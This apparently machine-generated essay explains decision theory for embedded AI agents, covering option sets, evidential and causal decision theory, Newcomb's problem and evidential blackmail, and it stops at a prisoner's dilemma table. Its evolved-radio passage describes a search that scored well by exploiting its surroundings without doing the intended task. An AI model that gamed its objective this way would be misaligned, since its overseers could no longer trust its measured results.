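# Defining a good decision for an artificial agent: the problem of the "best available action"

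## What a formal definition of a good decision has to supply

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. Programmers who want to trust an artificial agent in situations they did not foresee need a precise statement of what would make its choices good. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked which procedure, given a description of an environment, an agent embedded in it and some set of preferences, identifies the best action available to the agent. They thought nobody had yet found a satisfactory one.

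The environment here is everything that affects the outcome, including the agent. An embedded agent is one that its environment both contains and computes. For example, the processor that computes the agent's next move follows the same physical laws as the rest of the environment. The preferences determine which outcomes count as better. The procedure returns the best available action, meaning the action that a correct definition would return for that agent, in that environment, with those preferences.

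In a companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) concede that no machine could run the definition. They want it instead as a target for heuristics, which are decision rules that can run with limited time and memory. The description of chess as a tree of moves similarly gave chess programmers something to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argue that someone who cannot state what finding the best decision means in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice.

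### Utility, probability and luck

In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. The two acts are taking it and leaving it. The two states of the world, which the walker can't control, are rain and no rain. The three outcomes are dry but encumbered, dry and free, and wet. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the walker prefers an outcome. Suppose the utility is 0 for wet, 5 for dry but encumbered, and 10 for dry and free, and the probability of rain is 0.6.

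| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, so the walker should take it.

The utilities have to do more than rank the outcomes. Change them to 2 for being wet, 4 for being encumbered and 8 for being free, and the order of preference is exactly what it was. But leaving the umbrella now comes to 4.4 and taking it to 4, so the advice flips. A bare ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough for a definition of this kind, which needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. (The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them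 all by the same positive number, never changes which act wins.)

Soares and Fallenstein assume preferences of this sort, and remark that the difficulties they describe arise however one encodes the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the four main challenges to the theory. These disputes are real, but the problem of the best available action arises even for an agent with well-defined utilities.

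Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home and the day stays dry. This is the best outcome in the table, but it followed from the worse decision, because the odds favoured taking the umbrella when the walker chose. Decision analysts treat the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary, but other people find it hard to keep the two separate. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to read descriptions of medical decisions and their results, then rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician had the same information both times. Over all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by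 an average of 0.70 points.

Baron and Hershey grant that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. The students in their study had all the relevant information, so the outcome should not have affected their judgments. A formal definition must likewise evaluate a decision by the probabilities at the time of choice, not by what happened afterward. It must also specify whose probabilities these are, because an agent and an engineer who has read the agent's source code may assign very different odds to the same event.

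Agents usually learn something before they act, and what they learn is called an observation. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. If the walker first hears a forecast of either rain or sun, there are four policies without randomisation: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only after a forecast of rain, or take it only after a forecast of sun. In many problems, it makes no difference whether the agent chooses the best action after making the observation or the best policy before making it.

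### The obvious recipe, and where it is complete

With these pieces the definition looks easy. List the actions open to the agent. For each one, work out what would happen if the agent took it, as a set of outcomes with probabilities. Average the utilities, and return the action with the highest average. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σ P(a → o) u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a → o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. The best available action is whichever a on the list has the largest EU(a), or any one of them if several tie.

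In a board game, every input to the formula can be specified. In noughts and crosses with three squares left, the rules supply one action for each empty square. They also determine what each action leads to: a mark appears in that square, and the opponent chooses between the other two if the game is not already over. Once we assign probabilities to the opponent's replies and count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the formula returns a move. The program that does the calculation can be deterministic without causing any difficulty, because it is not part of the board. It can place a mark in each of the three squares in its model of the board and work out the results without modelling itself.

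*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the same arrangement with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses as input and outputs pixels, and Alexei's task is to find the input that gives the highest score.

"Embedded Agency" pairs Alexei with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that does not know which environment it is in. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, which it calculates by summing over all computable environments that fit the history so far. An environment whose program is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. This method works even when the agent knows very little about the world, and under some assumptions AIXI can be shown to do reasonably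 well in every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments in its sum could contain it. Like Alexei, it is outside its environment, and the method depends on that separation.

### A program inside the world it acts on

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is part of the environment she wants to improve. Her action is one more fact about that environment, so she has no separate function that takes her action as an input.

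Soares and Fallenstein make the difficulty clearer by considering a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, and anyone with a complete description of both could in principle work out which. A formal definition therefore has to say in what sense the program "could" take any other action, and what would happen if it did, even though its code ensures that it never will in that situation.

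The difficulty arises even in a very simple example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss. The agent is a program, A, that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by returning 5 or 10. The universe is a second program, U, which returns 10 if A returns 10 and 5 if A returns 5. Only the money matters, so 10 is the better choice. But suppose that A, as written, returns 5. Then "A returns 10" is a false statement about a fixed program, as mathematically false as 7 + 5 = 13, and to work out what U would return if A returned 10, we have to reason from that falsehood. We can see from the code that U would return 10, but only by treating A's output as a variable we can change while holding everything else fixed. That variable is easy to identify in a two-line universe, but a description of a real environment down to its transistors doesn't label any part as the agent's action.

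The textbook framework excludes such cases. The umbrella table relies on the assumption, spelled out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that acts and states are logically independent, so that no state of the world rules out any act. This assumption is harmless for a walker and the weather. For a deterministic embedded program, however, a full description of the state of the world includes the program's code and inputs, which rule out every act but one. Each column of the table then has only one entry, so there are no alternatives to compare.

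The noughts-and-crosses program is also deterministic, yet nobody hesitates to say that it had three moves to choose from, so the difficulty is not simply one of free will. We could safely say this about the program because the rules of the game fixed the moves and their consequences independently of what it would do. An embedded agent has no such rules, so the definition itself has to specify which actions are available and what would follow from each. Five years after the original agenda, Demski and Garrabrant still held that nobody could say, even in theory, what optimisation by such an agent is.

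### Newcomb's problem

These gaps matter beyond logic because sensible ways of filling them can give different answers. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers know from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

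| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor's forecasts are right 90% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and count utility in dollars. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence, so P(a → o) is the probability of outcome o given the news that the agent does a. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about, so P(a → o) holds the contents of the box fixed. Taking both is then worth exactly 1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, however likely the million is.

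Both calculations use the same payoffs, the same predictor and the same formula, but they rank different actions highest. So "maximise expected utility" identifies the best available action only once we specify how to read the arrow. The umbrella example hides this because carrying an umbrella neither changes the weather nor gives any evidence about it, so the two readings agree.

The same problem can arise in more realistic settings than one with a predictor giving away a million dollars. It requires only that some part of the world respond to a forecast of what the agent will do, and the forecast can be imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an artificial agent dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well and can often predict its behavior.

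### Why the definition has to cover games

Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that identifies the best action in every setting, and they care less about whether it is called "decision theory." They want their definition to cover choices that depend on the choices of other agents, including programmers and predictors, though one might think such choices belong to game theory.

A formal definition of a good decision has to cover the agent's whole environment, including other agents, rather than leave other agents to game theory. A game-theoretic analysis starts from a list of players with their moves and payoffs, so someone must already have drawn the line between the agent and everything else. In the cases at issue, where to draw that line is part of the question. Suppose that two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences. One can describe them as two players or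 as one decision that takes effect in two places, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that how much an agent seems to control depends on where one draws the boundary around it. Newcomb's problem is hard to treat as a game for a different reason. The predictor is not a player in the usual sense because it has no payoffs of its own, but the agent still has to choose which boxes to take. The definition has to give an answer in both cases, and game theory can inform that answer, but its categories cannot be the starting point.

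### The parts that need separate treatment

The recipe can fail at several points, and fixing one does not fix the others. It needs a source for its list of actions. Soares and Fallenstein take this list as given in their companion paper, along with the set of possible observations, but admit that finding it may be hard when the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. The recipe also has to define the arrow in P(a → o) for actions the agent will not take. When the agent is a fixed program, this includes saying what it would mean for that program to return something else, and what would then be true of similar programs.

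The definition also has to specify what the procedure ranks. It could rank single acts given what the agent has observed, or whole policies before any observation, and the two rankings may disagree when someone else is predicting the agent's policy. Predictors raise a further difficulty because the environment in which a choice is evaluated may itself depend on how the agent chooses. When several agents predict one another, that dependence is circular.

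A procedure with all of these parts could still be the wrong one. EDT and CDT can each return a definite action in Newcomb's problem, but they return different ones. Precision does not make either of them correct, so judging between them requires a standard separate from the definitions.

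## Which actions count as available to an agent

In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT recommend different acts, but the problem gives both the same two options, taking one box or taking both. A description of a physical machine covers its wires, currents and code, but somebody still has to specify which events count as things the agent can do. This matters because adding or removing an option can change which one is best. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) points out that even if we knew everything a rational agent believes and wants, we couldn't predict what it will do without also knowing its options.

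Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to the next room. It can push at a door that it knows is jammed half the time, or take a long ramp that always works. If the door is jammed, the robot wastes time and has to use the ramp anyway.

| | Door free (0.5) | Door jammed (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the door | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Take the ramp | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The robot should take the ramp. It can't tell whether the door is jammed today, so a good account of options should give this answer either way.

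### Acts the robot is able to perform

A natural starting point is to count as an agent's options the outward acts it is able to perform, such as opening a door. While the door is jammed, a robot can't open it, so opening it is not an option. This account is appealing because the best available action is always one the agent can perform.

When the door isn't jammed, "open the door" is an available action, and its expected utility is 10, not 6. Supposing that the robot opens the door implies that the door isn't jammed, so the calculation leaves out the risk of a jam. The formula therefore selects the door, even though the ramp is better by the robot's own odds. Schwarz shows that the same error arises in EDT and CDT.

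*What are our options? (again)* quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Jane, a hiker, comes to a fast creek. She can in fact ford it, and doing so has the highest expected utility of the actions she can take, but she seriously doubts that she is able to. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it.

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, imagines two levers that each pay $100 when pulled, one of which sometimes sticks. If pulling either lever counts as an option, the two options tie, even though anyone would choose the reliable lever. The tie remains even if the chance of sticking is only 1%. Mullen concludes that an action is an option only if the agent is certain it can take it.

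But certainty about one's abilities isn't enough. Suppose the door has a keypad, and the robot doesn't know the code. It is certain it can press the right keys, since it can press any keys, but "enter the right code" is useless to it as an option. Schwarz makes this point with an eater who can't tell an edible berry from a poisonous one. He considers a stricter test, on which an act is an option only if the agent could become certain of doing it just by making a decision. "Enter the right code" fails this test, but so does "push at the door", because a cable in the robot's arm might have snapped.

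### Decisions

One response is to treat an agent's options as mental acts. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions instead of ordinary, non-mental actions. On Mullen's account, an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make.

The robot's list is now "decide to open the door" and "decide to take the ramp". The door may turn out to be jammed after the robot decides to open it, so that decision is worth 6. The robot should therefore decide to take the ramp, whether or not the door is actually jammed.

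Hedden argued that an agent can't be wrong about which decisions it can make, because its own mental state settles this and it knows its own mental state. Mullen rejects both steps, since an agent may be unsure about its own mental state and something outside it may block a decision. The philosophers' example of such a block is a demon that watches the agent's brain and strikes the agent down just before it makes a particular choice. In the robot, the equivalent would be a safety monitor that halted the planning program whenever it was about to select the door. Mullen quotes Hedden's reply that an agent in this position lacks a capacity it needs for the demands of rationality to apply to it.

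Mullen prefers to change the requirement decision theory places on an agent, so that it ought to do as much of its best option as it can. An agent that can only try should try, and one that can't even make the decision has nothing it ought to do. This may be fair to the robot, which had no way of knowing about the monitor, but it is awkward for a formal definition that has to return an action in every environment. If the chance of a jam is only 20%, for example, deciding on the door is worth 8.4 and the ramp is worth 7, but the monitor blocks the decision to use the door. Under Mullen's rule, there is then nothing the robot ought to do, even though it could still take the ramp.

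### Labels for motor commands

Decisions are also hard to describe finely enough. Schwarz borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his aim for the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. "Decide to shoot at the target" covers all of these combinations, and the marksman wouldn't understand a description that singled one out. "Decide to open the door" is also too coarse, since it covers every angle and force with which the robot might push.

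Jeffrey suggested treating an option as a gamble, for example opening the door with probability 0.5 and leaving it shut with probability 0.5. Schwarz sees something deeply right in this, but objects that the proposal doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. Nobody can program them into a robot in advance, because the robot has to learn when its movements succeed.

His own proposal is to give the agent a blank label for each of its control states. A control state is an internal state, such as a motor command, that the agent's beliefs and desires can produce and that then moves its body. The label X\* does not describe the door, the arm or the electrical signal, and it is logically independent of every ordinary fact. The robot assigns probabilities conditional on X\*, such as a 0.5 chance that the door opens. If it hears the hinges grinding, it can lower that figure without changing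 its list of options. With the utilities in the table, X\* beats the ramp once the chance of the door opening exceeds 0.625.

Schwarz notes that artificial intelligence systems already represent actions in roughly this way. A typical system has a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state of the world, given the current state and a motor command.

This account suits the robot best. It handles the jam, the snapped cable and the many angles of pushing, and it doesn't require the robot to be certain of anything about the outside world. But it doesn't solve the problem of the monitor, which is an obstacle like the jammed door, except that it is inside the robot. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents that can bring about every control state on their list, and concedes that an agent that merely suspects interference is a more worrying case. If the monitor halts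 the robot before it can choose X\*, the probability of being halted given X\* is zero, so the calculation leaves out the danger.

A label is also useful only within the agent's own reasoning. In *The Mystery of Agency*, a later paper revised after a 2024 workshop, Schwarz asks how an agent in a deterministic world could have more than one option. If the laws and the distant past are beyond the agent's control and together determine what it does, it seems able to do only that. He answers that it may be useful for a robot to represent its commands as interventions that come from outside the causal order and are always available. This representation is a fiction, since the commands have causes like everything else. But a formal definition starts from a description of the whole environment, including those causes, and must specify which states in that description are control states before it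 can label them.

### What an output channel leaves out

Engineers who build a machine with a fixed output channel can list every output, such as the 200 different signals its processor can send to the motors. But they may learn little from the list about what the machine can do, so they may still need this search.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for switch settings that gave 25 kHz. The algorithm tested each candidate in the physical circuit, not in a simulation. Its scoring rule also rewarded a strong output signal, even if the signal was noise, because the search would not get started otherwise.

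Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which held steady for the two milliseconds that the test sampled. The metal tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial. Other circuits also depended on their surroundings, and some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

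Soares and Fallenstein cite the radio as a case where an agent's actions may be hard to identify, but the example fits their point imperfectly. Bird and Layzell present the radio as a new sensor, which is an input. The algorithm's official list of actions already covered every circuit it tried, since each was a setting of the switches. Nobody had foreseen that one of those settings could make a radio. A list can therefore include every signal an agent can send and still leave out the descriptions people care about, such as "make a radio". This is less serious for an agent that learns the effects of its commands than for a designer who hopes to rule out dangerous acts by reading through the list beforehand.

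### Actions with parts, and agents without edges

Even "send signal 7" consists of many physical events. The usual formal version of causal decision theory (CDT) represents the environment as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the agent's action is one node in it. Soares and Fallenstein object that a sufficiently accurate description of the world would contain no such node, only many transistors whose joint behaviour amounts to the action. The transistors can be grouped into one node, but this loses information. Their example is an agent that might overheat and for which some actions take more computation than others. They think a graph could probably represent such a case, but that it isn't yet obvious how.

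Suppose the robot can either work out a delicate grip on the door handle from scratch, which heats the processor and may shut it down, or recall the same grip from memory. Both routes end in the same motor command, but only the first risks a shutdown. They are the same entry in a list of outputs, so adding a penalty for heat to each action would not separate them. To include the difference, each option would have to be a whole computation together with the command that ends it, which would make the list longer.

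The available actions also depend on where the boundary between the agent and its environment is drawn. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that distributes itself across several machines. Suppose the robot's planner runs on one server and the program that steers its arm runs on another. If the agent is the planner alone, sending a message to the second server is one of its actions, and a crash there is an event in its environment. If the agent includes both servers, the message is part of its internal processing, and the crash damages the agent itself. Physics does not determine which boundary is correct. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, in which case the agent does not act through a single output channel.

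### Programs that can give only one output

Soares and Fallenstein also consider a program whose only instruction is to return "Low", in an environment where "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. The example raises the question of whether "High" was ever available to the program. They ask how complex a decision algorithm has to be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. The question matters in practice for their project because a procedure they examine, which searches for proofs about the program's output, can return "Med" as the program's best available action.

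Schwarz's account of ability in *Objects of Choice* suggests a minimal criterion, though he wrote it for agents that already have beliefs and desires. He contrasts a person falling out of a helicopter, whose direction of travel doesn't depend on what they believe or want, with a hiker at a fork in the path, whose beliefs and desires settle which way they turn. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and an agent can do whatever an available decision would bring about. The robot meets this criterion even if it is fully deterministic, because with a different map or goal it would send a different command. The constant program has no map or goal to vary, so "High" is not available to it, whether we call it an agent with one option or no agent at all.

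The criterion also distinguishes between programs that behave identically. In the five-and-ten problem, a program might return 5 when 10 would pay more. If its code simply returns 5, then 5 is its only option. If it instead compares the two bills and returns 5 because its data wrongly record the ten-dollar bill as worthless, correct data would change its output. The ten was therefore available, and returning 5 was a mistake. Applying the criterion requires examining how a program arrives at its output as well as its behaviour.

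It's less clear what counts as a variation. Schwarz admits that the notion is vague for people, and asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation for somebody with a severe fear of spiders. The notion is even vaguer for programs. Suppose a program returns the word stored in a memory cell, and the cell contains "Low". All three outputs were available if the cell holds something like a preference, but only "Low" was available if the cell is just part of the code. On a generous interpretation of the test, a thermostat would also pass, since its output depends on the measured temperature and a target.

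Soares and Fallenstein deliberately leave all this aside because their paper is about how to evaluate each action once somebody has supplied the list. Near the end, they say that even someone content with CDT would still have to explain how to find the agent's action in the environment and which policies are available. Separating the two tasks is sensible, but they overlap. On Schwarz's criterion, we can tell whether an action is available only by asking what the agent would have done if it had believed or wanted something else, so listing the actions also requires an account of counterfactuals.

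## What would happen if the agent acted otherwise

Even with a complete list of actions, the arrow in P(a → o) still needs a definition. The agent will take only one action on the list, so every other action requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if something untrue were true. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the standard ways of defining these counterfactuals. Both are procedures that a programmer could write down, and they lead to different kinds of mistakes.

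### Conditioning and intervening

Under EDT, the agent starts with a probability for every way things might be, including every action it might take. To evaluate an action a, it discards all the possibilities in which it does something else, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and averages the utilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o).

P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of statistics, P(o and a) divided by P(a).

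CDT also needs to know what causes what, which it takes from its graph of causes and effects. To suppose an action, it deletes the arrows that lead into the action node, sets the node to a, and recalculates whatever lies downstream. Everything else keeps the probability it had before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose methods this version of CDT uses, calls the operation an intervention and writes it do(a), which gives

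EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) u(o).

In Newcomb's problem, the agent has some disposition d, either to take one box or to take both. The disposition influences the action a and, by way of the prediction, the contents b of the opaque box. Multiplying the probabilities along the graph gives

P(d, a, b) = P(d) P(a | d) P(b | d).

The intervention removes the factor for the action and leaves the others unchanged, so P(d, b | do(a)) = P(d) P(b | d). The right-hand side does not contain the action, so the box is as likely to be full as it was before, whatever the agent does.

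In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) run both procedures with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 on each choice.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

To evaluate taking one box, EDT uses only the top row and divides it by 0.5. This gives a 0.99 probability that the box is full and an expected value of $990,000. The same calculation on the bottom row gives $11,000 for taking both boxes. CDT instead uses the column totals, so the probability that the box is full is 0.5 under either action. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. The starting probability affects both CDT figures but not the $1,000 difference between them.

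In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) trace the whole disagreement between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to a single term. They divide the facts into those that the action influences and those that it doesn't, and call the second group K. Both theories treat the influenced facts identically, but EDT weights K by P(K | a), while CDT weights it by P(K). These weights differ only when the action gives information about K.

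A little information about the agent's choice can make the theories recommend different actions. With prizes of a million dollars and a thousand dollars, EDT recommends taking one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that, when the stakes are high enough, a predictor hardly better than chance creates a problem like Newcomb's.

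The procedures also require different data. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that an agent could estimate EDT's probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording their choices and outcomes. Estimating CDT's probabilities requires an experiment in which someone assigns the choices at random. That person must be outside the system, because a predictor who could foresee the assignments would fill the boxes to match.

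### Actions the agent is almost sure not to take

EDT divides by P(a), so it cannot evaluate an action when P(a) is zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this is the normal situation for a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, because an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take. Yudkowsky and Soares write their version of EDT so that it skips actions with probability zero. If an agent using this version is certain it will take a $1 bill and leave a $100 bill, it takes the $1, because it has no other action to compare.

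A designer could prevent this by keeping the agent a little unsure about itself. Soares and Fallenstein find that unsatisfactory and use an example with cosmic rays to explain why. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike it and reverse its choice. If that happens, it must pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. If it took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a cosmic ray, so EDT values the $100 at about $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. The agent's belief about itself is therefore correct, since it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck. CDT takes the $100, because an intervention cuts the arrow from the ray to the action.

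How much this counts against EDT depends on how certain an agent can be about its own choice. If a ray strikes one time in a million, an EDT agent prefers the $1 only when it puts the chance of choosing the $100 of its own accord below about nine in a million. Few people are that certain they will take the smaller amount. But an artificial agent that has read its own code might be, and a formal definition that starts from a full description of the environment leaves no uncertainty about the agent.

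Yudkowsky and Soares use the same two bills to explain the fault. If we learned that a sensible person had picked up the $1, we would suspect a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if the person had picked up the $1 in the actual situation, they would have been $99 poorer. An agent choosing an action needs to know what the action would cause, but conditional probabilities also reflect what might have caused the action.

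### Evidential blackmail

The cosmic ray is an accident, but somebody could also exploit EDT deliberately. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. It believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An AI researcher, known to be honest, has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

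Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there can't be a scandal, so it loses only the $100 million it pays. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it loses $150 million. EDT conditions on each action in turn, so it pays.

But the payment cannot prevent a scandal. CDT assigns the scandal the same probability p whether or not the agent pays. Paying then has an expected cost of 100 + 150p million and refusing has an expected cost of 150p million, so a CDT agent refuses. To see how expensive EDT's answer is, we can compare the expected losses of the two types of agent before anyone knows whether a message will come.

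| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Message arrives, loses $100m | No message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Message arrives, loses $150m | $0.6m |

On average, the paying agent loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2, and the refusing agent loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6. The scandal is equally likely for both, but the paying agent loses more because the researcher almost always writes to it when there is no scandal.

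An evidentialist can answer that an agent holding the message should compare itself with other agents that hold it, and that the payers among them lose less. That is true, but paying is also why so many agents with nothing to fear receive the message.

The example needs an extremely good predictor. Suppose the researcher's prediction is wrong equally often for agents that pay and agents that refuse. Scandals are so rare that even a few errors would account for most of the messages that refusing agents receive, so a refusing agent could hope that its own message was a mistake. EDT pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. That accuracy would be unrealistic for someone predicting a human, but less so for someone who can run the agent's code.

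### What self-knowledge can and can't repair

Evidentialists had a defence against earlier examples of this sort, such as the smoking lesion. In that example, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. For people who don't know whether they have the lesion, smoking would be evidence that they do, so EDT seems to imply that they shouldn't smoke, even though abstaining wouldn't prevent cancer.

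The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that the lesion affects the choice through what the smoker believes and wants, and that a smoker can notice an urge to smoke before deciding. The urge is already evidence of the lesion, so once the smoker has taken it into account, going on to smoke reveals nothing more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the urge. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, largely accept the defence in this case. They add that in a population of agents that all followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

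Soares and Fallenstein designed the blackmail case to escape this defence. The connection between paying and the scandal comes from the message, not from the agent's desires. The message rules out both "the agent pays and there is a scandal" and "the agent refuses and there is no scandal". Even if the agent knows all its own beliefs and desires, as long as it gives some probability to each choice, it still concludes that a scandal is impossible if it pays and certain if it refuses. The test of ratifiability, which checks whether paying still looks best once the agent expects to pay, doesn't help either, because paying passes it.

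If the agent knew itself well enough to be certain that it would refuse, it could no longer condition on paying, so it would refuse. An agent certain that it would pay would likewise pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT is safe here only if someone else works out the right action and trains the agent to be certain of choosing it. A definition of the best available action can't depend on this, because the definition is supposed to identify the right action.

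### The charge of managing the news

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He thought that an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem is acting to get good news about the box's contents, even though its choice can't change them.

Evidentialists have a good reply. An agent estimating how well it will do by taking one box should consider only the possibilities in which it takes one box, and in 99% of those the million is there. The average behind CDT's figure of $500,000 includes many cases in which the agent takes one box and finds it empty, although the agent knows this hardly ever happens. EDT also doesn't advise self-deception. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, that it would not recommend a pill that made the agent believe everything was wonderful. Evidentialists can add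 that in a deterministic world, the agent's future is as settled as the contents of the box. Nobody calls making a sandwich managing the news, even though in such a world it also reveals something that was going to happen all along.

Isaacs and Levinstein accept that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove Lewis's point, since theories that give no weight to news also recommend taking one box. They still think he was right about EDT, and offer a new case. A man's captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. They show him a light in each of two rounds. If he is to be tortured, each light has a 90% chance of being red; otherwise, each has a 90% chance of being green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he would make the same choice both times. In the most careful version,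 one light is bright and the other dim, in random order, so he never has exactly the same experience twice. He is now looking at a red light.

If he doesn't pay, his chance of being tortured is 90%. If he does, he may have already rigged this light, so its colour is weaker evidence. His chance of being tortured given a red light then falls to about 86.7%, so under EDT he should pay. But he can't change how the coin landed. Captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't, and those who pay also lose their money.

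The tickle defence doesn't apply, because the choice he actually makes in both rounds weakens the evidence, whatever urges come before it. The case doesn't need a predictor either, only a man who knows that he behaves consistently. It is also worse for EDT than another case Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, in which an agent facing Newcomb's problem pays $1 not to learn what is in the opaque box. That agent knows that it would take both boxes if it saw the contents, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. By paying, it at least prevents a later choice that it would now regret. The prisoner's payment affects no later choice except whether he wastes another dollar.

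The evidentialist's method of considering only possibilities in which the agent performs the action therefore doesn't always give sensible advice. It gives a serious argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it also leads the prisoner to pay for a weaker warning.

### Causal graphs and copies

CDT avoids all of these mistakes, but it needs a causal graph. For most purposes, we can use Pearl's methods to learn that graph from experiments. However, these methods don't cover how to represent the agent itself. Even after someone has grouped a machine's transistors into a single action node, it may not be clear what an intervention on that node would change.

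MacDermott and colleagues show that this can change the answer. Suppose two agents run the same source code, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each agent's policy is what the code compiles into. Changing one agent's policy could mean changing the physical result of compiling the code on that agent's machine, which leaves the other agent unchanged. It could also mean changing how the code compiles everywhere, which changes both agents. MacDermott and colleagues draw a different graph for each meaning. They say that Pearl's notion of causation is the physical one, so CDT normally uses the graph in which the agents are separate.

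In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the first number in each cell of the payoff table is the row agent's utility.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

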